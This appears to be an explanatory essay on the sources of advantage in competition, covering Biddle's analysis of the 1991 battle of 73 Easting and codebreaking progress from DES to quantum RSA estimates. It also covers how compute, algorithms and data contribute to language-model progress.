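Thomas Keaney gave more credit to air power and objected that Biddle relied on one brief battle, as did Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts in a joint article. Keaney added that the Iraqis rarely massed in a defensive line as large as the one at 73 Easting. Biddle replied that the battle involved only about 100 of at least 1,200 armoured vehicles in a blocking force that stretched over more than 80 kilometres. He said attacks on the rest of this force had similar results.

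The critics also attributed much of the Iraqis' poor performance to the bombing. Biddle pointed out that Iraqi troops had performed little better in the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s, when they faced no serious threat from the air. This is good evidence that bombing did not create the weakness, but it does not show how much worse the bombing made it.

Mahnken and Watts proposed "situation awareness", or how accurately each side understood what was happening, as a better explanation. Biddle thought the idea was too vague to test, and noted that Iraqi attacks at Khafji and Burqan had surprised the coalition but still failed with heavy losses.

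### Testing the argument on other wars

Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) considers three kinds of explanation for military outcomes, which the Dupuy Institute summarises as numerical preponderance, technological superiority and force employment. Measures of preponderance include troops, population, economic output and military spending, while force employment covers tactics, doctrine and skill. Using databases of twentieth-century wars and battles, Biddle found that the standard measures of military capability predicted outcomes no better than a coin toss.

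Biddle argued that since 1918 successful armies have survived modern firepower by using what he calls the modern system, in which troops disperse, use cover, and coordinate infantry, tanks and artillery so that each protects the others. Improvements in enemy weapons do little harm to armies that have mastered this system but make other armies steadily more vulnerable. The results of fighting between two skilled armies should therefore change little over time, while the gap between skilled and unskilled armies widens. He concluded that the statistical record, case studies and simulations fitted this theory better than rival theories.

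The statistics are stronger evidence against the rival theories than for his own. The Dupuy Institute notes that combat modellers often leave out force employment because they believe they can't measure its effects, so a statistical test has to rely on indirect signs such as a widening spread of results.

Numbers may matter more than the coin-toss result suggests. Yigit, in *Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes*, analysed 660 battles from 1600 to 1982 and found that the ratio of the two forces was a valid guide to the outcome. The two findings may be compatible, because a country's population or budget is a poor measure of how many soldiers it has at a particular battle, and Yigit's period includes three centuries before the firepower that Biddle's theory concerns.

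According to a review of Biddle's *Military Power* (2005), force employment matters as much as numbers and technology. Biddle makes the stronger claim that force employment mattered more than either in twentieth-century warfare. The evidence supports the reviewer's version better. The book leaves out guerrilla and nuclear war, according to another review, so its results may not apply to other kinds of conflict.

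### Skill as a third source of advantage

The ability to use equipment well can outweigh both a larger stock and better technology. At 73 Easting the smaller force won, and in run A a skilled defence cost the technically superior side more than 70% of its vehicles. Iraq had spent heavily on Soviet equipment, but its crews could not get the full value from it. Biddle therefore warned the United States against paying for new weapons by cutting training. (Some writers make a related argument about AI, that military advantage depends on how fast armed forces adopt it.)

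The war is weaker evidence that new weapons favour attackers in general. Blagden (2021) explains in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* that some scholars measure the offence-defence balance by the attacker's casualties per defender or per unit of territory taken. By that measure, attack looked extraordinarily easy in 1991. But the simulated attackers in run A had the same weapons and suffered very heavy losses, so the real attackers' low losses mainly reflect their lead in skill and technology over a particular opponent.

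## Codebreaking: faster machines against better mathematics

Attacking a code and defending it both take computation, so the effort each requires can be measured in the same unit. This makes it easier to separate the contributions of machines and methods than it was for the Gulf War, where analysts had to reconstruct a battle in a simulator. Both have improved enormously since the 1970s, and published records show roughly how much each has helped the attacker.

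### Trying every key

A cipher scrambles a message according to a key, a string of bits (zeros and ones) that the sender and receiver share. An attacker who knows the cipher but not the key can always try every possible key, called a brute-force attack. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and on average the attacker must try half of them. Each added bit therefore doubles the number of keys to try, while the user only stores one more bit and does slightly more arithmetic. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, each added bit roughly halves the ratio-for-success.

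The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, used 56-bit keys, which allow about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possibilities. Twenty years later, officials still claimed that breaking one DES message would take months on computer networks costing millions of dollars. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights nonprofit, disproved this with a search machine that it built in less than a year for under $250,000. In July 1998 the machine tested 88 billion keys a second and found a DES key in 56 hours. The previous record, set by a network of tens of thousands of computers, was 39 days.

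The search was somewhat lucky, since at that speed the machine covered only about a quarter of the keys. A full search would have taken nine and a half days. According to the chip company Rambus, most of the budget went on one-time research and design, so a second machine would have cost much less. In January 1999, a worldwide effort that used the machine reached 240 billion keys a second and found another key in under 23 hours (EFF, 1999).

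Accumulated hardware could defeat DES because its key length had stayed the same for two decades. A 128-bit key has 2⁷², or about 4.7 × 10²¹, times as many possible values as a DES key, and EFF's machine would need about 10²⁰ years to try them all. A billion machines, each a million times faster, would still need about 120,000 years and would cost $250 trillion at the original's price. If computing speed doubles every two years, an attacker gains one bit of key length every two years, so it would take 144 years before a similar machine could search a 128-bit key as quickly as EFF's searched a DES key.

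This protection requires little extra computation from the user. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which replaced DES, scrambles each block of data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. The longer key therefore takes about 40% more work to use, but it squares the number of keys an attacker has to search.

Even when a defence takes few resources, people still have to adopt it. The US government had pressed industry to use DES or something weaker, and EFF cited a count of 747 encryption products that contained DES, between a third and a half of the market.

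### Factoring and the forecast of 1977

Sharing a secret key is difficult for two people who have never met. RSA, named after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, avoids this problem with a public key. The receiver chooses two large prime numbers *p* and *q*, publishes their product *r* and an exponent *e*, and keeps the primes secret. Anyone can encrypt a message *m* by computing the remainder of *m*ᵉ divided by *r*. The receiver decrypts it with a second exponent *d*, chosen so that *d* × *e* leaves remainder 1 when divided by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

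For example, if *p* = 5, *q* = 11 and *e* = 3, then *r* is 55 and *d* is 27. The message 2 becomes 2³ = 8, and dividing 8²⁷ by 55 leaves a remainder of 2, the original message. Anyone who knows *p* and *q* can easily find *d*, so an attacker who can factor *r* can read every message.

In August 1977 RSA's inventors published a message encrypted with a 129-digit *r*, now called RSA-129, and offered $100 for the solution. Rivest estimated that factoring a 125-digit number of this kind would take at least 40 quadrillion years, even on an imaginary machine that did one multiplication of such numbers every nanosecond. A team factored RSA-129 in April 1994, after less than 220 days of the main computation on more than 1,600 volunteers' computers and a few larger machines. Atkins, Graff and colleagues, in *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, describe how they did it. (The title is the decrypted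 message.)

They estimate that the work took 4,000 to 6,000 mips years, where one mips year is a year's work for a computer that executes a million instructions a second. Spread over 220 days, that is a computing speed a few hundred times lower than the one they attribute to the machine Rivest had imagined.

The forecast failed because the mathematics improved. Atkins and colleagues calculate that with a newer method, Rivest's machine would have had a fair chance of success in two months, 240 quadrillion times faster than he predicted. They suspect that he miscounted the zeros and should have said 4 quadrillion years, which would reduce the gain to a factor of 24 quadrillion.

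The team used the quadratic sieve, which looks for two numbers *x* and *y* whose squares leave the same remainder on division by *r*. Then *r* divides (*x* − *y*)(*x* + *y*), and about half the time *x* − *y* shares just one prime factor with *r*. If *r* is 527, for example, 23² leaves remainder 2 and 25² leaves remainder 98. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 196, or 14². Since 23 × 25 leaves remainder 48, the squares of 48 and 14 leave the same remainder. The difference 48 − 14 is 34, which shares the factor 17 with 527, or 17 × 31.

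For RSA-129, computers collected 8.4 million relations like the ones for 23² and 25², and a parallel computer then took 45 hours to find combinations that made squares. Computers can collect relations independently, so the method makes good use of a large stock of machines.

### How much came from machines

The record in 2020 was RSA-250, a 250-digit number. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, report that it took about 2,700 core-years, meaning years of work for one processor core. They used the number field sieve, which also combines relations into squares but finds them more efficiently when the numbers are large. For a number *n*, the work grows roughly as

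- exp(√(ln *n* × ln ln *n*)) with the quadratic sieve
- exp(1.92 × (ln *n*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *n*)^(2/3)) with the number field sieve.

These formulas allow a rough estimate of how much of the progress came from more computing and how much from better methods. By the first formula, factoring RSA-250 with the quadratic sieve would take about 280 million times the work of RSA-129. The 2020 team did perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times the work, depending on how many instructions one assumes a modern core executes. Better methods therefore reduced the work by a factor of roughly 28,000 to 280,000. The extra computing alone would have moved the record from 129 digits to about 170 or 180.

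The calculation stretches the quadratic sieve far beyond any number factored with it, and both formulas leave out terms that nobody knows exactly. Grace (2013) was more cautious in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. She found that the factoring record had grown by about 5.5 digits a year, while the processor time behind each record had risen about ten-thousand-fold since 1990. She concluded that hardware's share of the progress was unclear, partly because the record-setters had no time limit. Her estimate that algorithmic gains were 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains describes her six areas in general, including chess and Go programs, and is not specific to factoring.

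Boudot and colleagues made a cleaner comparison over a shorter period. They also solved a discrete logarithm problem, which is related to factoring and can be solved with the number field sieve, and tested their program on the same type of processor that another team had used for a smaller problem in 2016. The new problem was about 2.25 times harder, but its most compute-intensive stage would have taken about 3,100 core-years on those processors, compared with 4,000 for the earlier team. Better parameters and variants of the method had therefore improved efficiency almost threefold on the same hardware.

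The records of September 2026 owed more to hardware and engineering. Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit RSA-260 using about 4,900 days of computing time on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that AI developers also use. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, he put the cost at about $414,000. AI coding agents helped him adapt existing software to the GPUs, which he estimated made the sieving about ten times cheaper, but he still used the number field sieve algorithm. In the same month Stephen Weis, a security engineer at the AI company Anthropic, factored an 896-bit number in ten days. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* reports that he used up to 2,048 GPUs and about 30 GPU-years, again without significantly improving the algorithm.

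The formula for the number field sieve implies that factoring a 1,024-bit key, a size that some older equipment still uses, would take about 30 times the work of the 896-bit number, or 900 GPU-years. 10,000 GPUs could do this in about a month. A 2,048-bit key would take about 35 billion times the work of the 896-bit number, or roughly a trillion GPU-years. Ten million GPUs would need 100,000 years.

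### An attack that avoids factoring

Later in 2026, researchers in San Diego and Nancy published an attack that forges RSA signatures without factoring anything. To sign a document with RSA, the signer applies a secret exponent to it, and anyone can check the result with the public exponent. The attacker first needs temporary access to a device or service that applies the secret exponent to whatever numbers it receives. After very many queries and a long computation, the attacker can forge signatures without further access.

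The Russian magazine Хакер, in *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026), reports that the attack on a 1,024-bit key took about 1,380 core-years, while factoring the key would take 500,000 to a million. For 2,048-bit keys, Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports that the attack reduces the work from 2¹¹² operations to 2⁹⁰. This is a factor of about four million, equivalent to 22 doublings of computing speed. The researchers used no GPUs and wrote their code by hand.

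The practical threat is small so far. RSA signatures usually add padding, a fixed format for the data, which prevents the attacker from getting the kind of access the method needs. Other experts had also not yet reviewed the work. But cryptographers had generally assumed that forging a signature was as hard as factoring the key, and it is much easier under the conditions the method requires.

A larger advance would be a factoring algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the key's length. In November 2026 rumours spread that OpenAI or Anthropic had found one. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) reports that neither company had announced such an algorithm. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson crossed out his blog comment, which had prompted much of the discussion, and asked people not to cite it as confirmation.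 Even a proven polynomial-time algorithm could be too slow to use on real keys.

### Quantum computers

In 1994, Peter Shor published a polynomial-time algorithm for quantum computers that would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer public-key system with shorter keys. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer large enough to run it on real keys. Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, are error-prone, so engineers plan to combine many physical qubits into each reliable "logical" one. Researchers therefore measure progress by estimating how many physical qubits an attack would take.

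Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits. They assumed a flat grid of superconducting qubits with an error in about one of every thousand operations. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, kept the same hardware assumptions and reduced the estimate at least twentyfold. The new design uses about 1,400 logical qubits, compared with about 6,200 under the 2019 formula, but performs about two and a half times as many of the most resource-intensive operations.

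Estimates fell further in 2026. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) uses error-correcting codes that need fewer physical qubits per logical qubit. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) assumes a different kind of qubit, whose design suppresses one of the two main types of error. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) gives the figure for 2010 in the table below.

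| Estimate | Physical qubits to break RSA-2048 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2010 | About 1 billion | |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | More efficient circuits |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Better algorithm, same assumed hardware |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | 100,000 | More compact error correction |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, October 2026 | 22,593 | Different qubits and codes |

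Another paper from 2026, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, goes lower still, using atoms as qubits.

Only the step from 2019 to 2025 isolates the effect of better methods, because the later designs also change the assumed hardware. Chip's *Szyfrowanie bankowe może paść w 90 minut?* (2026) notes that the cat-qubit estimate is unreviewed theory from Alice & Bob, a company that builds such qubits. The estimate assumes that each qubit suffers one kind of error about once a century. If that error happened once an hour, the attack would need about 45,000 qubits. Using fewer qubits can also make the attack slower. The cat-qubit machine would take 3.14 days, and cutting that to 1.25 hours would require about 611,000 qubits. Even so, the estimates fell by orders of magnitude before anyone had built a machine of the required size.

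Elliptic curves are no safer. The cat-qubit paper estimates that breaking the 256-bit curve behind several cryptocurrencies would take at most 30,000 qubits and an hour. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the first large quantum computers with fast operations could break some cryptocurrency keys while a payment was awaiting confirmation.

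Longer RSA keys would be a poor defence against such a machine. In Gidney's estimates, moving from 2,048 to 8,192 bits raises the number of computationally demanding operations about 42-fold and the number of logical qubits less than fourfold. With ordinary methods of multiplication, decrypting would take the user about 64 times as much computation, so the defender's workload would rise about as fast as the attacker's.

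Defenders are therefore moving to mathematical problems for which nobody has published an efficient quantum algorithm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued its first three standards based on such problems in August 2024. Ciphers like AES need only a longer key. The best known quantum search reduces the trials needed to find a 128-bit key from 2¹²⁸ to about 2⁶⁴, and a 256-bit key raises the number back to about 2¹²⁸. Neither change protects messages that an attacker has already recorded and can decrypt later.

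### Why accumulation fails where a new method can succeed

When everyone has more computing power, the defender benefits, at least against known classical attacks. If computers become twice as fast, an RSA user can use a key about 26% longer with the same delay. Starting from 2,048 bits, that multiplies the work of the number field sieve by about 4,000, while the attacker's machines are only twice as fast. Having more computing power than rivals also gives an attacker little advantage. A state with ten times as many chips as its neighbour can search by brute force for keys only 3.3 bits longer in the same time.

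The defender chooses the key's length, and the work of attacking a key rises far faster with length than the work of using it. More chips let an attacker try more keys, but a new method can change how quickly the work grows with key length. The quadratic sieve and then the number field sieve slowed that growth for RSA, which now needs keys of about 3,072 bits to match the security of a 128-bit cipher. Shor's algorithm would go further and remove most of the benefit of longer keys.

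A mathematical advance is also unusually powerful in codebreaking because millions of users rely on the same few mathematical problems. One discovery can weaken all of their keys at once, whereas a brute-force search has to start again for each key. Defenders can change systems if the discoverer publishes, but they may not know they need to if the discovery stays secret.

Vendors can be slow to adopt longer keys even after a public warning. In 2018 Boudot and colleagues bought a new network switch, list price $2,000, that came with a 768-bit RSA key. Researchers had broken a key of that size in 2009. Accumulated computing power is enough to break such keys, and an attacker who faces a properly sized key can still look for flaws in the software that uses it.

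## Language models since 2012: the shares of compute, algorithms and data

Language models have improved because developers used more compute, better algorithms and better data, usually all at once. The effects of the three are harder to separate than in codebreaking, where Boudot and colleagues could test their program on the same type of processor that an earlier team had used. AI companies often keep their training compute secret, and models soon score close to full marks on any given test. Estimates of algorithmic progress therefore vary widely.

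### Measuring the fall in compute

The simplest way to estimate the yearly rate of algorithmic progress is to compare models that reached the same level of performance at different dates. If the compute they needed fell tenfold in two years, the gain is about 3.2-fold a year.

Few language models perform at the same level, so researchers also fit statistical models to larger collections of them. They estimate how much of the improvement extra compute explains and count the rest as algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares this with how economists estimate technological progress, as the growth left after accounting for measured inputs. Such a remainder includes everything the researchers did not measure separately, such as better training data.

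Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied the statistical approach to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Gundlach and colleagues give the total gain from that study as about 22,000-fold. A 2.8-fold annual gain would reach that total in a little under ten years, which is shorter than the period studied, so the two figures match only roughly. Physical training compute grew about ten-million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms would then account for about 38% of the growth in effective compute and physical compute for 62%.

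### Why the estimates run from 3-fold to 60-fold a year

Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that

capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate *k*, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

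This result depends heavily on *k*, because if extra compute helps less, more of the improvement must come from algorithms. The Llama 2 models alone imply a 4-fold yearly gain and the Llama 3.1 models a 20-fold one, and the uncertainty ranges from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. The central estimate also rose from 6-fold to about 9-fold when the researchers followed the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable ones.

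The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025 and tracks those that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. The median rate across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was about 60-fold.

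MIRI's figures describe catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match an existing level of capability. Frontier progress is how far better algorithms raise the capability of the strongest models. Catch-up can be faster because followers can train on a stronger model's outputs (distillation), which the first developer to reach a level cannot do. Unlike the 2024 study, MIRI's analysis also includes post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on general text (pretraining).

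Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed the evidence in a February 2026 post for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. His best guess was 10-fold a year for all kinds of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. Ho also described a serious criticism from another researcher, Parker Whitfill. The 2024 study assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given date, and Whitfill pointed out that this is false and could bias the result in either direction. The true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

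| Estimate | Yearly gain | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | About 3-fold | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold (1 to 50) | Mostly pretraining, most capable models |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold | Catch-up, including post-training, 2023–2025 |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | 10-fold (2 to 50) | All training, a personal judgement |

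A direct comparison supports the lower part of this range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) used about as much training compute as GPT-3 (2020) but scored much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Epoch AI infers from this a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

The catch-up rate is the relevant rate for questions about followers, such as how soon a small group could train a model with some dangerous ability. It is a poor guide to how much the leading developer gains from algorithms, because the leader cannot get ahead by imitating others.

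### Testing improvements one at a time

An efficiency gain of 10-fold a year is hard to reconcile with the changes developers have visibly made. Ho notes that OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, which implies a million-fold gain at that rate. Yet the two models' algorithms do not look very different.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the source of the gains by experiment. (They first released their paper in November 2025 and later revised some of its figures.) They took a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. These tests, called ablations, gave modest results:

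- A newer way of representing word order (rotary encoding) saved a factor of 1.44.
- A newer activation function, the formula that each unit of the network applies to its input, saved 1.17.
- Rescaling the numbers before each layer of the network instead of after it saved 1.87.
- AdamW, the now usual rule for adjusting parameters, saved 1.67 compared with a simpler rule.
- Different schedules for the size of those adjustments changed efficiency by less than 5%.

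Multiplying these gains together exaggerates their combined effect. When the researchers reverted four components at once, the modern versions were only 1.33 times as efficient as the old ones, while multiplying the gains from separate tests gives 3.55. They also compared the modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads text in order and updates a limited memory as it goes. The measured gain was 7.9-fold, compared with 21.7-fold when the separate gains are multiplied.

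Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a design suit each other. A Ford Model T engine might work worse in a modern car than in the original, so a test that swapped engines would exaggerate how much engines alone had improved.

The researchers used estimates from other papers for changes that were too awkward to test at this size. These were gains of 2-fold from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3-fold from better data, and 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9-fold gain gives a total of about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold estimate is about 290 times larger.

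### Gains that grow with compute

To find out how the gains depend on scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of small sizes. They measured how fast the prediction error fell towards its floor as compute *C* increased. The distance from the floor was proportional to

- *C*^(−0.093) for the modern transformer
- *C*^(−0.067) for the LSTM.

To match a transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM therefore needs compute that grows as *C*^(0.093/0.067), or about *C*^1.39. The transformer's advantage grows as *C*^0.39, so each tenfold increase in its compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. On the fitted curves, the advantage was 7.9-fold at a fairly high error and 29-fold at a lower one. The researchers estimated that it was about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared.

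An early-style transformer, with a scaling exponent of −0.089, improved with scale almost as fast as the modern one, so the researchers treat the gains from most later refinements as independent of scale.

Gundlach and colleagues identified one other change whose benefit depends on scale, a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule implying that, with 100 times the compute, a developer should use about 29 times the parameters but only 3.5 times the text. In 2022 a team at Google DeepMind, using a model called Chinchilla, found that both should grow about equally, or about 10 times each for the same increase in compute. The correction saves little compute in small training runs but more in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this saving from published formulas rather than measuring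 it, and they note that it is unclear which rule many developers followed.

Extending these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, gives a total gain over the LSTM of about 3,360-fold:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |

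On a logarithmic scale, which is needed because the gains multiply, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of this reconstructed gain. The total gain is equivalent to 2.1-fold a year and is 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate. The difference could be due to better data, better tokenisation, many small innovations that the researchers did not count, or an error in the exponents.

Scale dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the starting point. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, illustrates this with an imaginary history in which developers adopt the transformer in 2018 and then only make it bigger. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold by 2025, a study that compares the two will report tenfold algorithmic progress since 2018, although nobody improved an algorithm in those years. Gundlach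 and colleagues find the same effect in their figures. A series of growing mixture-of-experts transformers gains 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at 2-fold.

The essay estimates that, apart from the transformer, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have saved less than a factor of 10 in compute. This conflicts with a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the gain had reached about 4-fold a year by 2025. Over seven years, that rate would amount to a gain of about 16,000-fold.

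Part of the conflict may come from what people count as an algorithm. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, then buys more chips, and the larger cluster reaches only 40%. If its engineers get back to 60%, they have made training 1.5 times as fast. But someone who counts both this gain and the full increase in chips has counted the same progress twice. The essay's author, who claims no expertise in training language models, suspects that Amodei's figure includes many gains of this kind. Double counting is a real problem, but its role in Amodei's figure is speculation about private data.

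### How far the small experiments can reach

Extrapolation is the weakest step in the reconstruction. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped below about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so applying their results to recent large models means extending the curves by around five orders of magnitude. Over that range, a small error in an exponent produces a very large error in the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the curves fixed to their measured values at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the estimated total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it.

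The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers had spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap, as they did for the simpler rule for adjusting parameters that AdamW replaced. Researchers long thought that rule was much worse than AdamW for training transformers, until a 2025 study found that the right settings nearly closed the gap.

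Cunningham and colleagues write that the paper shows "conclusively" that algorithmic progress has favoured large scale. Ho is more cautious about relying on one study. The study's evidence is strong for the sizes it tested, where the fitted curves match the data closely, and earlier work on speech found a similar difference between transformers and LSTMs. The 352-fold figure is much less certain. The study also covers methods only up to 2023, so it provides little evidence about reasoning models, which are post-trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

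### Why a division into shares breaks down

If an algorithm's benefit grows with compute, the credit for progress depends on the order in which one counts the changes. Gundlach and colleagues put total algorithmic progress at only about 20-fold for a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10²². Consider the whole step from an LSTM trained with the smaller amount to a 2023 model trained with the larger one. Measured by the compute an LSTM would need, this is a gain of about 4.4 billion-fold, which the same figures divide in two ways:

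| Order of the changes | Gain from algorithms | Gain from compute | Algorithms' share (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New algorithms, then more compute | 20 | 218 million | 13% |
| More compute, then new algorithms | 3,360 | 1.3 million | 37% |

Neither order is the correct one. A factor of 168 appears only when a developer has both the new algorithms and the larger budget, so it should be attributed to the two together.

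Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this in a simple model. The usual assumption is that capability equals effective compute, *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute. They replace it with

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where min(*A*, *T*) means whichever of the two is smaller. Suppose that *A* and *T* are both 10, so capability is 100. Raising *A* to 100 changes nothing, because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms. If *T* then also rises to 100, capability jumps to 10,000.

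If algorithmic gains depend on scale, a developer with few chips gains little from reading about the leader's methods. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at the smallest scales, algorithms improved 20-fold over about a decade, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would give. They add that any limit on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, could also slow algorithmic progress. Researchers could even miss some methods entirely, because a method that helps only at large scale may look unremarkable in a small test.

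Cunningham and colleagues also reply to this reasoning. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. They had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed budget, or for methods suited to computers far larger than any they could use. If compute stopped growing, research might turn towards small training runs, as it already has to some extent in university labs.

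This reply is plausible, and it limits what one can infer from the historical record about a developer who faces a lasting shortage of chips. The experiments do not rule out better methods for small runs. But researchers with small budgets have always existed, and Ho suspects that methods with huge gains at a fixed scale are hard to find, since otherwise somebody would probably have found them already.

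### Data as the third input

Ho argues that most of the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency may come from better training data. Early language models learned from lightly filtered web pages. Developers now remove poor text, adjust the mixture of sources, pay experts to write examples and use existing models to generate more. As evidence of how much developers value this work, Ho notes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions on data.

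The usual way of comparing algorithms, by prediction error, can miss this gain. Prediction error depends on the text a model has to predict, so models trained on different collections are hard to compare. Test scores avoid this problem, but developers can choose training data that resembles the tests, and a model may then improve faster on tests than on other work. Ho thinks this should reduce confidence in the fastest estimates only slightly, since models carry over some of what they learn to new tasks.

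Direct comparisons of data sets give mixed results. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large 2024 study that claimed a 10-fold gain in efficiency for its own new collection, while most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of each other. A later experiment compared openly published training recipes and data from 2019 to 2025. OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* gives the conclusion in its title and notes that the experiment covered only pretraining and used relatively small models. The small scale matters here, as in the LSTM experiments, because methods that look minor in small models may help more in large ones.

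Nanochat, a small language model that anyone can train, offers a rough illustration. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests how this 600-fold saving might break down:

- 6-fold from cheaper hardware
- 5-fold from better learning algorithms
- 2.5-fold from engineering that makes better use of the chips
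- 8-fold from better data.

These factors are guesses that fit the total, and only the cost figures were measured. The large factor for data is plausible because GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat was trained on a curated collection of educational text, which prepares a model well for tests of knowledge.

Statistical studies have not settled the matter. Ho and his co-authors estimated that more of the gains in language models came from more efficient use of data than from more efficient use of parameters. But Ho calls this weak evidence, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

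Even if data's share of progress were known, data would count partly as accumulation and partly as technical advance. Filtering web text is a method that others can copy once someone publishes the procedure or the filtered collection. Thousands of expert-written solutions are closer to a stock, which a rival has to buy or gather again. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that better filtering gives a one-time boost, while developers can keep producing post-training data and may be able to automate part of that work. If so, spending on data could become a more lasting source of advantage than filtering has been.

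Better data also helps explain recent progress that scale dependence cannot. Ho observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. A method that works better at large scale gives no extra benefit while the scale stays the same.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Two OpenAI models from 2025 show how a stronger model may need less training compute than a weaker one. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February, when many people doubted that larger pretraining runs were still worth their cost. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many found the model disappointing and took it as support for those doubts. GPT-5 followed in August. On the scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5, set to reason at length, scored 2.65. The gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 came in six months and is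 about as large as the best models' usual improvement over a year.

SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip and AI industries, claims that OpenAI built GPT-5, like the earlier reasoning models o1 and o3, by post-training GPT-4o, a model from 2024, rather than by starting a new, larger pretraining run. Much of the post-training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. If the claim is correct, GPT-5 overtook GPT-4.5 without another pretraining run as large as GPT-4.5's. A regulator who counted only training compute might then rank GPT-4.5, the weaker model, above GPT-5.

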